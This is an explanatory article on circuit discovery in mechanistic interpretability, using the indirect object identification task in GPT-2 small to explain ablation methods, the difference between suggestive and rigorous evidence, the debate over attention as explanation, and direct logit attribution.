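# Exploratory and rigorous methods in circuit discovery: from suggestive evidence to validated circuits

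## Circuits in a language model and the example used throughout

Circuit discovery is the attempt to find which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour and how they do it. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies the internal computations of networks much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. This work is needed because training sets millions or billions of numerical parameters, and in almost all cases nobody knows what steps those parameters carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process, in which researchers pick a task that the model can do, divide the model into parts, find the parts that matter for the task, propose a function for each, and test the proposals.

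The field's common reference point is a study of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how the model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification, or IOI.

### Inside a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. The model computes a score, called a logit, for how well each token in the vocabulary would continue the text. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to one.

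GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture that most modern language models share. It has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Each layer contains 12 attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. At every token position the model holds a vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. The heads and the MLP of each layer read from this vector and add their results to it:

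stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream at each position into logits for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. Since the stream is a running sum, a head in layer 2 can affect layer 9 directly, and a researcher can ask how much each part added to the final result. Layer normalisation complicates the sum because it rescales the stream before each layer reads it and again before the unembedding, by an amount that depends on everything in the stream at that position.

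Attention heads are the only parts of the model that carry information between token positions, and in GPT-2 they carry it only from earlier positions to later ones. The query-key part of a head determines which positions it attends to. It computes a vector called a query at the current position and a vector called a key at that position and every earlier one. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key and applies a softmax, which turns the results into weights that add up to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The output-value part determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to and in what form it writes the result into the residual stream.

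Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* illustrates this with the text "The Eiffel Tower is in". An attention head at "in" might put nearly all its weight on "Tower" and copy the information that the landmark is in Paris, which earlier layers had already added to the residual stream at "Tower". The stream at that position holds much more than the word itself, so the attention pattern alone does not show which part the head moved.

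Textbooks usually present the heads of a layer as a block, with their results joined together and multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is mathematically the same as running each head independently and adding up the outputs, so researchers can treat a single head as a unit. The MLP works on one position at a time. In GPT-2 small, it expands the 768 numbers into 3,072 neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to 768. Roughly speaking, heads move information and MLPs transform it. MLPs have been harder to understand. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis for that reason, and much of the early work on circuits concentrates on attention.

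### The model as a graph

The model's computation can be drawn as a computational graph. Each node is a step, such as the output of one attention head, and an edge connects two nodes when the output of the first is part of the input to the second. Because each layer takes as input the sum of all earlier outputs, every head or MLP has an edge to every head and MLP in later layers. An edge into a head can also specify whether it feeds the query, key or value.

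A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computational graph that someone claims is responsible for a particular behaviour, and a component is any node in that graph. Wang and colleagues also run circuits on their own by feeding a sentence to the model, disabling every node outside the circuit, and reading the logits. The circuit's output therefore depends on how the researcher disables the other nodes.

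A circuit also depends on what counts as a node. The earliest work on circuits, in image models, used features, which are human-interpretable properties of the input that the network encodes in its activations (the numbers it computes on a given input). *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how later studies extended the term to connections between architectural parts such as heads and MLPs. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, so the choice of node greatly changes the size of the search. It also changes what a finding means. Wang and colleagues used one head at one token position as a node and left the MLPs running throughout. Their circuit can therefore support claims about which heads matter for IOI, but it doesn't show what the MLPs contribute.

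All of the available units have drawbacks. Single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things, so the claim that a head is in the circuit may be true of only one of the head's jobs. Many researchers now use learned features instead. They train a small auxiliary network, most often a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the model's activations as a combination of a few active directions from a very large set, and they hope that each direction has one meaning. A circuit built from such features may be easier to read, but it leaves out part of the original computation. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which substituting the reconstructed activations into GPT-2 small lowered its performance by 10% when the autoencoders had trained on data from the task, and by 40% when they had trained on general text.

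### Removing a component

Researchers disable, or ablate, a component by running the model on an input and replacing the component's output with a value that carries no information about that input. Three kinds of replacement value are common.

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over some reference set of inputs.
- Resampling ablation sets it to the output that the component produced on another input, drawn at random.

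Setting an activation to zero can remove more than the information it carries about the input, because nothing in a network makes zero mean "no information". Nanda gives the example of an activation that always lies between 100 and 102. Later layers can rely on the 100 as a constant, and only the variation around it carries information about the input. Setting the activation to zero also removes the constant, which may break the model on every task, including tasks to which the component contributes nothing. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy in practice. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that with zero ablation, a circuit had to keep more components to continue performing well.

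Replacing an output with its average avoids this fault but can introduce another. If a component's outputs always lie on a circle, their average is the centre, which later layers never received in training. Resampling always supplies a value that the component does produce, but it comes from a different sentence and may contradict the other components' outputs.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage that a replacement can cause. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input, which is what the researcher wants to measure. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which can make later layers treat the input as a different one or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To estimate how much of the measured damage is spoofing, they searched for the constant value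 that hurts performance least. On the IOI task, for the median head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small, that constant caused 11.1% of the damage caused by zero, 17.7% of the damage from resampling and 33.0% of the damage from the mean. Most of the damage that standard ablations measure for a typical component therefore comes from the replacement value.

### The indirect object identification task

An IOI sentence names two people, then repeats one name as the subject of a second clause and stops just before the other name should appear. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the standard position labels are IO for "Mary", the indirect object; S1 for the first "John"; S2 for the second "John"; and END for the final "to", where the model must predict the next token. The task can be solved by choosing the name that occurs only once.

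Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". They filled in names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a short list of common words. Each template also has a version with the first two names swapped, so a model that always repeated the first name, or always the second, would be right only half the time. Every word they inserted is a single token, so sentences from the same template line up token by token.

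That alignment matters for ablation, because Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and had to choose which sentences to average over. They built a reference set with the same templates but three unrelated names, with sentences such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in these sentences, and no single answer is correct. IOI sentences all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have kept the information that a name is repeated, which is most of what is needed to solve the task. Wang and colleagues also averaged separately within each template, so that the grammatical role of each position stayed constant. An ablated head can therefore still pass on that a name is at a certain position, but not which name it is or whether it has appeared before.

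The usual score is the logit difference: the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, and it gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A logit difference converts directly into a ratio of probabilities, because the softmax divides both names by the same total and the total cancels:

P(Mary) / P(John) = e^(logit of Mary − logit of John) = e^3.56 ≈ 35

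"Mary" is therefore about 35 times as probable as "John" at the average logit difference. Each drop of 0.69 in the difference halves this ratio, and at zero the two names are equally likely.

The score measures only the choice between the two names. The average probability of the correct name was 49%, so about half the probability went to other tokens, such as "the" or "her", which could also continue the sentence. If "Mary" has a probability of 49% and the logit difference is 3.56, "John" has a probability of only about 1.4%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, presumably because it counts an answer as right only if the correct name beats every other token. A circuit that accounts for the logit difference explains how the model picks the right name, but not how it comes to predict a name at all, which may involve other components.

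### Why the field still uses it

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use IOI constantly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the 2022 study the standard for tracing a circuit by hand. New search methods are usually tested on IOI first. Of the thirteen discovery algorithms that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) gather in *CircuitKIT*, a software library, seven have so far been validated only on GPT-2 and IOI. Researchers also value IOI because its circuit is already documented. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses it as an outside check on a theory developed with much larger models, since other people had already chosen the model and the task and assigned the heads their roles. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) runs the task on two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with variants that include passive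 sentences and sentences about three people.

Wang and colleagues defended such a narrow subject by analogy with biology, where detailed study of a few model organisms has produced knowledge that applies well beyond those species. GPT-2 is an imperfect model organism. Sharkey and colleagues want one that is open, takes little compute to run, has a repeatable training process, and exists in several copies trained from different random starting points. They note that the models used so far meet only some of these criteria. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) fills one of these gaps by testing IOI on OpenAI's model and on five versions of GPT-2 small that a Stanford project trained with the same recipe but different random seeds.

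The more serious objection is that IOI was easy, for reasons Nanda lists. The task follows a rule, so a comprehensible mechanism was plausible from the start. Templates supply plenty of examples, and there are exactly two candidate answers to compare. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the correct answer while leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged, which gives researchers a ready-made contrast for their experiments. The construction is also common in English, so devoting parameters to it would have helped the model during training. Most behaviours researchers want to explain lack several of these advantages. Seth and colleagues identify the shortage of well-matched prompt pairs as the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a few canonical tasks.

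Critics call this streetlight interpretability, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Sharkey and colleagues argue that tasks chosen for their simplicity are misleading about how hard it would be to find the circuit for an arbitrary behaviour, and they report that attempts on less convenient behaviours have been less successful. Nanda considers the criticism fairly legitimate but adds that nobody could be sure beforehand that a circuit could be found even for this task. Together, these points suggest treating IOI as the easiest realistic test, so failure is strong evidence against a method but success doesn't show that it would work on harder tasks.

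Some researchers now use AI agents to run interpretability experiments, and IOI is an obvious task to give them. But the circuit is so well known that an agent that reports finding it may be recalling it from its training data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 answers a question about the circuit by describing its main parts and listing individual heads by number, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, where the lead authors worked.

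## Exploring versus confirming, suggestive versus rigorous evidence

Someone who does not already know the IOI circuit has to form a hypothesis about how the model picks "Mary" and find out whether it is true. Neel Nanda describes a mindset for each task. When exploring, a researcher tries to become less confused about the model and to form hypotheses, and when verifying, the researcher tries to disprove them. Nanda advises switching between the two mindsets regularly, and he calls methods exploratory or confirmatory according to which mindset they serve. Exploratory methods often produce pictures or large tables that someone has to interpret, while a confirmatory method should ideally give a score that other researchers can trust.

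"Exploratory" and "confirmatory" describe what a researcher uses a method for, while "suggestive" and "rigorous" describe how strongly the result supports a claim. Exploratory evidence can therefore be strong, and confirmatory evidence can be weak. All four combinations occur in the IOI study.

### Four combinations in one study

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit with three main groups of attention heads. Duplicate Token Heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads carry this information to the end of the sentence. Name Mover Heads, also at the end, attend to the earlier names and copy one to the output, and the S-Inhibition Heads steer them away from "John".

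The search for the Name Mover Heads was exploratory, because its purpose was to find out where to look, and rigorous, because it intervened on the model and measured the effect. For each head, Wang and colleagues replaced its direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence about three unrelated names, then measured the change in the logit difference. They did not need to guess beforehand which heads would matter. Replacing any of three heads in the late layers lowered the logit difference sharply. Replacing either of two others raised it, so those two normally push against the correct answer.

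Wang and colleagues then examined where the three helpful heads attend, an exploratory step that gave only suggestive evidence. On average, the heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, so the researchers guessed that the heads copy whatever name they attend to. The attention pattern could not settle this, because it shows which tokens a head reads from but not what the head outputs.

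A confirmatory test can also yield only suggestive evidence. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that the Duplicate Token Heads attend to the earlier occurrence of a repeated token and copy its position. They tested the heads on sequences of random tokens, where a head that responded only to names or to the sentence templates would have failed. Both heads attended strongly to the earlier occurrence. They describe this as partial validation, since it does not show what the heads copy, and list checks on the weights that they had no time to do.

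The test of the position signal was both confirmatory and rigorous. The hypothesis was that the Duplicate Token Heads and another group, the Induction Heads, pass on the position of the first "John" and not the name itself. If so, replacing their outputs with outputs from sentences that give a different position should do great damage, while using outputs from sentences with another repeated name in the same position should do almost none. Either prediction could have failed, but the damage in the first case was at least 88% of that caused by the same replacement in the S-Inhibition Heads, and in the second case it was under 8%.

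### Nanda's axes and traps

Nanda sorts techniques along four spectrums, two of which are the distinctions above. The third runs from general to specific. Measuring how much each component adds directly to the correct logit works for many circuits, whereas a test for one known type of head finds only that type. The fourth runs from scalable to labour-intensive. Nanda warns newcomers against dismissing labour-intensive methods, because people who automate before they understand any example closely can easily fool themselves.

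His example of rigorous evidence is an experiment in which copying a single activation from one input to another flips the answer. That activation very probably holds the information that distinguishes the two inputs. A common example of suggestive evidence is a theme found in the texts on which a neuron responds most strongly. The neuron may respond more weakly to something else. The theme can also depend on the choice of texts. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which people gave very different meanings to the same internal direction depending on the dataset.

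Since every technique can mislead, Nanda recommends keeping track of which ones fail in the same way. Ablation and activation patching both replace a component's output, and another component may compensate for either replacement. If both show no effect, the second result adds little to the first. The theme of the texts that most activate a neuron can also mislead, but for different reasons, so its agreement with a patching result is stronger evidence. Some failures also make only one kind of result unreliable. When Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The small drop was therefore poor evidence that the heads don't matter, though a large one would have been decent evidence that they do. Even a large drop needs checking, since removing GPT-2 small's first MLP breaks the model on every task.

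The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for Nanda's interpretability software library TransformerLens, applies this advice to IOI. It openly gives up rigour for speed, using eight prompts to look for suggestive evidence of the known circuit. It warns against confusion, which is having no hypotheses, gathering a lot of data and not knowing what to do with it. It also warns against dogmatism, which is holding on to a wrong hypothesis or avoiding the experiments that might disprove it.

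To avoid both, the tutorial writes down rival hypotheses early. One is that the model moves both names to the end of the sentence, where an MLP deletes the repeated one. The other is that a head attends only to "Mary" because something has inhibited its attention to "John". The first is more plausible if MLPs write most of the answer into the logits, and the second if heads attending to "Mary" do. Nanda admits that he knew the answer when he wrote this, so the example demonstrates the reasoning more than it shows how often such guesses succeed.

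### What a circuit paper can claim

How much evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. A paper about a circuit may make any of these, and they tend to get harder to support:

1. These components matter for the behaviour.
2. They are connected in this way.
3. Each of them has this role.
4. Together they run this algorithm.
5. No other account fits.

A single example sentence can show the difference between suggestive and rigorous evidence. Suppose that changing the output of the S-Inhibition Heads weakens the model's preference for "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". This shows that the heads matter, but not whether they act on the logits directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore changed only what these heads send to the queries of the Name Mover Heads. The Name Mover Heads then attended more to the first "John" and less to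 "Mary", which established a connection between the two groups of heads.

It did not establish what signal passes along the path. The signal might mean "avoid the name John" or "avoid the fourth word", and the two can't be told apart in this sentence because its fourth word is "John". Wang and colleagues had to construct cases in which they conflict. They found that both were present and that position had the larger effect.

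A further question is which algorithm the model uses. "Choose the name that occurs once" and "choose the name that is not the subject of the last clause" both give "Mary" here. If an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" comes in the middle, both names occur twice, so the first rule leaves no name to choose, while the second still gives "Mary". GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23% of such texts, up from 0.7%, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The model evidently relies on repetition, as the circuit implies. But it still preferred the right name in about 77% of cases, which eliminating repeated names alone doesn't explain.

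Matching a model's answers is a weaker standard than matching its steps. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate stages also match the model's activations.

The claim that no other account fits is the hardest to defend. Wang and colleagues also built a smaller circuit, without the heads that take over after an ablation or the heads that oppose the answer, and it reproduced the model's average logit difference about as well as their full circuit. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list moving from "a circuit" to "the circuit" among the field's common gaps between evidence and claim. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50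 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method behind them allowed. They inferred the strength of a claim largely from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the figure is a better measure of loose wording than of error.

There may not be a single correct account of a network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without treating one level as the real one, and the most useful level depends on what they want to predict or change. On this view, researchers can reasonably claim that their account is better than specific rivals at a stated level of detail, and this claim is testable.

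Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) divide the ladder differently in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They add a step below all five claims, which distinguishes information present in a component from information the model uses. They also put roles before connections, and expect researchers to return to earlier questions, including whether heads were the right unit to study. Their examples from neuroscience show why a single intervention rarely settles a role or a connection. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops its song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden loss disrupts regions downstream, so the immediate effect overstates what the silenced region does. In mice preparing a movement, activity in one hemisphere recovers after a brief silencing, but it does not recover in time if both hemispheres are silenced.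 Researchers had to compare the two experiments to tell that each hemisphere can restore the other.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether several kinds of weaker evidence are together enough to establish a head's role. In one case, where the language model Qwen added and subtracted clock times, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. A simple classifier could read information about the task from the heads, and restoring the leading head's normal activation in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Many papers would have assigned the head a role based on this evidence.

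Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation. The head was therefore carrying something broad about the prompt rather than the instruction to add. None of the heads that Quirke tested this way transferred a computation cleanly, though the full test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task. This failure counts against a portable role but not against every role, because a head could do a real job in one prompt without storing it in a form that works in another. The IOI test of the position signal had a similar design, with outputs moved between sentences and a matched control, and there the hypothesis passed.

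### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science distinguish how a scientist arrives at an idea from the reasons for accepting it. Hans Reichenbach named these the context of discovery and the context of justification in 1938. For example, the chemist August Kekulé reported that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accepted the structure because of how benzene behaves. Karl Popper held that logic applies only to testing ideas, and that psychology should study how they arise.

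Exploring and confirming do not correspond neatly to this division. The search that led Wang and colleagues to the Name Mover Heads is also part of the evidence that those heads matter, unlike Kekulé's daydream, which was not evidence. But a search usually cannot justify the interpretation that researchers build on its results. Sharkey and colleagues write that the field has commonly conflated hypotheses with conclusions. They want researchers to treat any first description of a component as a hypothesis and check whether it makes good predictions about the network.

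Many later philosophers disagreed with Popper and argued that discovery has methods worth studying. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend three that biologists use: dividing a behaviour into simpler functions, assigning each function to a part, and rebuilding the system from the parts. Their example is a study in which Chris Olah's team examined neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Generated images suggested that certain neurons detect curves, and the neurons' responses to natural photographs supported this. To rule out that the neurons were detecting only a limited set of curved objects, the team showed them synthetic curves and found that they responded regardless of colour or fill. The team then built a curve detector by setting its weights by hand, and it responded much as the original did. Kästner and Crook value this mixture of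 evidence because researchers make many choices when generating images, which leaves room for confirmation bias.

Williams and colleagues would start by carefully describing the behaviour itself, before looking inside the model. Edge cases and failure patterns can already rule out mechanisms at that stage, as the texts with two repeated names do for IOI. Looking inside also always involves assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are linear and rarely active. Exploring with that tool is unlikely to reveal a feature that is neither linear nor rarely active.

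### Why the data that suggested a hypothesis test it poorly

A test is informative to the extent that the hypothesis could have failed it. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the hypothesis is true) / P(result if it is false)

If a researcher would have adjusted the hypothesis to fit any data, the probability of a good fit was 1 whether the hypothesis is true or false. A good fit therefore doesn't change the odds that the hypothesis is true.

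Searching over many components has a similar effect even when nobody adjusts anything deliberately. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matters for some behaviour, but each has a 5% chance of looking important because of accidental features of the test sentences. About seven heads will then look important. Running the same sentences again will "confirm" all seven, because the network is deterministic. On fresh sentences, if the accidents are independent, there is a 70% chance that none of the seven looks important again. Statistical corrections can help with these false positives, but they cannot show that a finding extends to untested kinds of input.

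That limit applies to the headline score for the IOI circuit, which recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues had selected heads largely by their effect on the logit difference, using sentences from the same templates they later used for scoring. Testing on new combinations of names helps rule out a circuit that depends on particular names, but not one that is specific to those templates. The texts with two repeated names and the sequences of random tokens were better tests of this, although the random tokens gave only suggestive evidence.

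Besides using new inputs, researchers can make a test independent by measuring something they did not use to form the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues guessed from attention patterns that Name Mover Heads copy names, and then calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a name. The name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Attention patterns do not determine that rate, so the guess could have failed the test. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) states the general requirement that a proposed mechanism "should generate observations beyond those used to construct it".

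Automated systems have begun to build in this separation. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), an AI agent proposes a role for a component, then must design an intervention to test it and state the expected result before any code is written. If the evidence refutes the hypothesis, the agent must propose a new one. Stating the prediction in advance makes it harder to reinterpret a failure as a success, but the test is still weak if the prediction only restates the observation that prompted the hypothesis.

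## What attention patterns and direct logit attribution can show

Most circuit investigations begin with an ordinary run of the model, in which the researcher saves the activations and reads them without changing anything. This takes little compute and often suggests the right hypothesis, but each reading depends on assumptions that the researcher cannot check this way.

### From attention to use

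Suppose that a head at the end of an IOI sentence puts most of its attention on "Mary". The natural conclusion is that the model uses the name "Mary" to make its prediction. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The head puts a large weight on the position of "Mary".
2. What the head takes from that position is information about the word "Mary".
3. The head writes a substantial amount of this information into the residual stream.
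4. A later part of the model reads what the head wrote, and this changes the prediction.

The attention pattern establishes only the first premise, and any of the others can fail.

A head can attend strongly to a position and still write almost nothing to the residual stream. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) found that in Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention on a typical prompt went to the marker at the start of the text. This marker is always the same, and its position can't hold anything about the words that follow because information flows only forwards.

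One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B suggests that the sink lets a head add very little to the residual stream when the pattern it responds to is absent. This head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. A head's output is the sum of the value vectors at each position, weighted by attention. Barbero and colleagues found that the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head adds little when it attends to the marker. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a correction for this, which is to consider the size of each position's vector along with its attention weight.

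The marker still affects how the model processes text. When Barbero and colleagues removed it from Gemma's input, attention spread more evenly, and changing a single word disturbed the representations of the other words much more. Some sinks also carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis arguing that, in models that process both images and text, the sink encodes global information and influences the output.

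The second premise fails when a position holds information from elsewhere, as "Tower" does in Nanda's Eiffel Tower example. The TransformerLens tutorial adds that a full stop may hold a summary of its whole sentence. In a clearer case from IOI, the S-Inhibition Heads attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John" and mainly collect the information that the name is repeated. A literal reading of the pattern would be that they fetch the name itself for the output.

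A head's output may also go unused. GPT-2's last layer runs its heads at every position, including the second "John", but no later attention layer can move the results to the end of the sentence. What those heads attend to from "John" therefore can't affect the prediction after "gave a drink to".

Even when the outputs could matter, the attention pattern may be nearly the same whether the model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that told a model not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the mention of the forbidden word received 1.1% of the attention when the model used the word anyway and 1.2% when it obeyed, while "Do not" received 0.6% either way. These averages over heads could hide a few that behaved differently, but they rule out the explanation that the model had overlooked the instruction.

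### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in natural language processing debated a similar inference in 2019. Many papers displayed attention weights as a heat map over a text and treated the highlighted words as the reason for the model's answer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice, mainly on recurrent networks. These networks read a text word by word, in both directions, and update a running summary at each step. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the summaries, and the model uses that average to make its prediction.

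Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a model's answer, they should agree with other measures of which words matter. They compared rankings of each text's words by attention weight and by gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word. On movie reviews the rank correlation was about 0.44, where 1 would mean the same order. On posts about hockey and baseball it was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the correlation on movie reviews rose to about 0.67. This is consistent with the concern that positions can mix information from several words, since attention to a position is more informative about a word when the position holds only that word.

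Jain and Wallace tested whether changing the attention weights changes a model's answer, as it should if the weights explain that answer. When they shuffled the weights at random and held the rest of the network fixed, the output often hardly changed. They then searched, separately for each text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights that differed from the originals by nearly the maximum possible amount. In one negative review, the prediction stayed the same even though the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was". Hospital notes on diabetic patients were an exception, probably because a few words in them settle the diagnosis.

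Jain and Wallace conceded that a real model might never produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) made this their main objection in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing, but objected that the search detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them, then chose new ones freely for every text. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only possible one.

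Their experiments added the missing controls. With all attention weights set equal, performance on a news dataset fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, so that dataset was no use for testing claims about attention. They also trained eight models from different random starting points to measure how much the weights normally vary. The weights varied widely for patients without diabetes, which made Jain and Wallace's alternative weights look less remarkable.

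Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. The models managed this, although their weights differed from the original's less than those found by the text-by-text search. To test whether the new weights were equally informative, they imposed each set of weights on a simple network that processes each word without its context. On movie reviews, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original model's weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights had therefore captured something about which words matter, but on one of the four datasets the alternative weights did just as well.

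The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that a model can reach the same answer with different attention, so an attention pattern does not give a unique explanation. It can still be informative, especially when combined with other measures. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment by Serrano and Smith, who removed words to see how soon the model's decision flipped. Ranking the words by attention combined with its gradient identified the important ones better than ranking them by attention alone.

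The models in this dispute had one attention layer, and the question was which input words mattered. Circuit researchers instead ask what each of many heads does. An attention pattern accurately shows them where a head reads, but they need another method to learn what it writes.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution splits an output score into the amounts that each component adds to it directly. It relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Let r be the stream at the end of an IOI sentence after the last layer, and let c₁ to cₙ be everything that was added to it there, including the outputs of all heads and MLPs and the initial encoding of the token and its position:

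r = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

The final normalisation subtracts the mean of the stream, divides by a scale s, and applies a learned multiplication and shift. Every step except the division is linear, so a researcher can absorb these steps into the component outputs and the unembedding. The unembedding has one vector u for each token in the vocabulary, and each logit is a dot product plus a constant b:

logit of Mary = (r · u_Mary) / s + b_Mary

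Subtracting the same expression for "John" and replacing r by its parts gives

logit difference = (c₁ · d) / s + (c₂ · d) / s + … + (cₙ · d) / s + (b_Mary − b_John)

where d = u_Mary − u_John. Each component's direct contribution is therefore its dot product with d, divided by s. The scale depends on the whole stream, but the method fixes it at its value in the run under study, and the sum is then exact. The constants do not belong to any component. In GPT-2 they favour "John" over "Mary" by about 1, and the TransformerLens tutorial cancels them by using every sentence twice, with the names' roles exchanged.

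A stream of two numbers is enough to show the arithmetic. Let u_Mary be (3, 1) and u_John be (1, 2), so d is (2, −1). Suppose two heads and an MLP write the whole stream, and their outputs sum to (4, 4). For simplicity, the normalisation only divides by the root mean square, which is 4, and there are no constants.

| Component | Output | Output · d | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (4, 1) | 7 | +1.75 |
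| Head B | (−1, 1) | −3 | −0.75 |
| MLP | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Whole stream | (4, 4) | 4 | +1.00 |

The normalised stream is (1, 1), which gives "Mary" a logit of 4 and "John" a logit of 3, so the contributions add up to the logit difference of 1. The MLP adds 1.25 to both logits, so it contributes nothing to the difference.

### What the attribution misses

Direct logit attribution leaves out indirect effects. When the S-Inhibition Heads influence the Name Mover Heads, the method assigns all the resulting change to the Name Mover Heads, because they write the name.

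Direct logit attribution also does not predict what would happen if a component were missing. Without head A in the example, the stream would be (0, 3), the scale would fall to about 2.12, and the logit difference would be −1.41. Subtracting head A's contribution from the total gives −0.75 instead.

In GPT-2, the normalisation matters less than how other heads respond when a head is removed. On the tutorial's eight sentences the average logit difference is 3.55, and the method attributes 2.99 of this to L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero). Removing that head at the final token would leave 0.57 if nothing else changed, but it leaves 2.92. The normalisation scale changes by only about 4%, whereas L10H7, which normally lowers the difference, lowers it by about 1 less, and L10H10 adds another 0.8. The 2.99 correctly measures what L9H9 wrote in the original run, but it is a poor estimate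 of how much the model depends on that head.

Later components can also cancel what an earlier one wrote. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a first-layer head in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. Six of the eight heads in the third layer together remove about 91% of that head's output from the residual stream by writing roughly its negative. When the researchers hid the early head's output from the value inputs of those six heads, most of the erasure stopped, so the heads were responding to that output. One possible reason for the erasure is that the stream has limited room and the model clears information it no longer needs.

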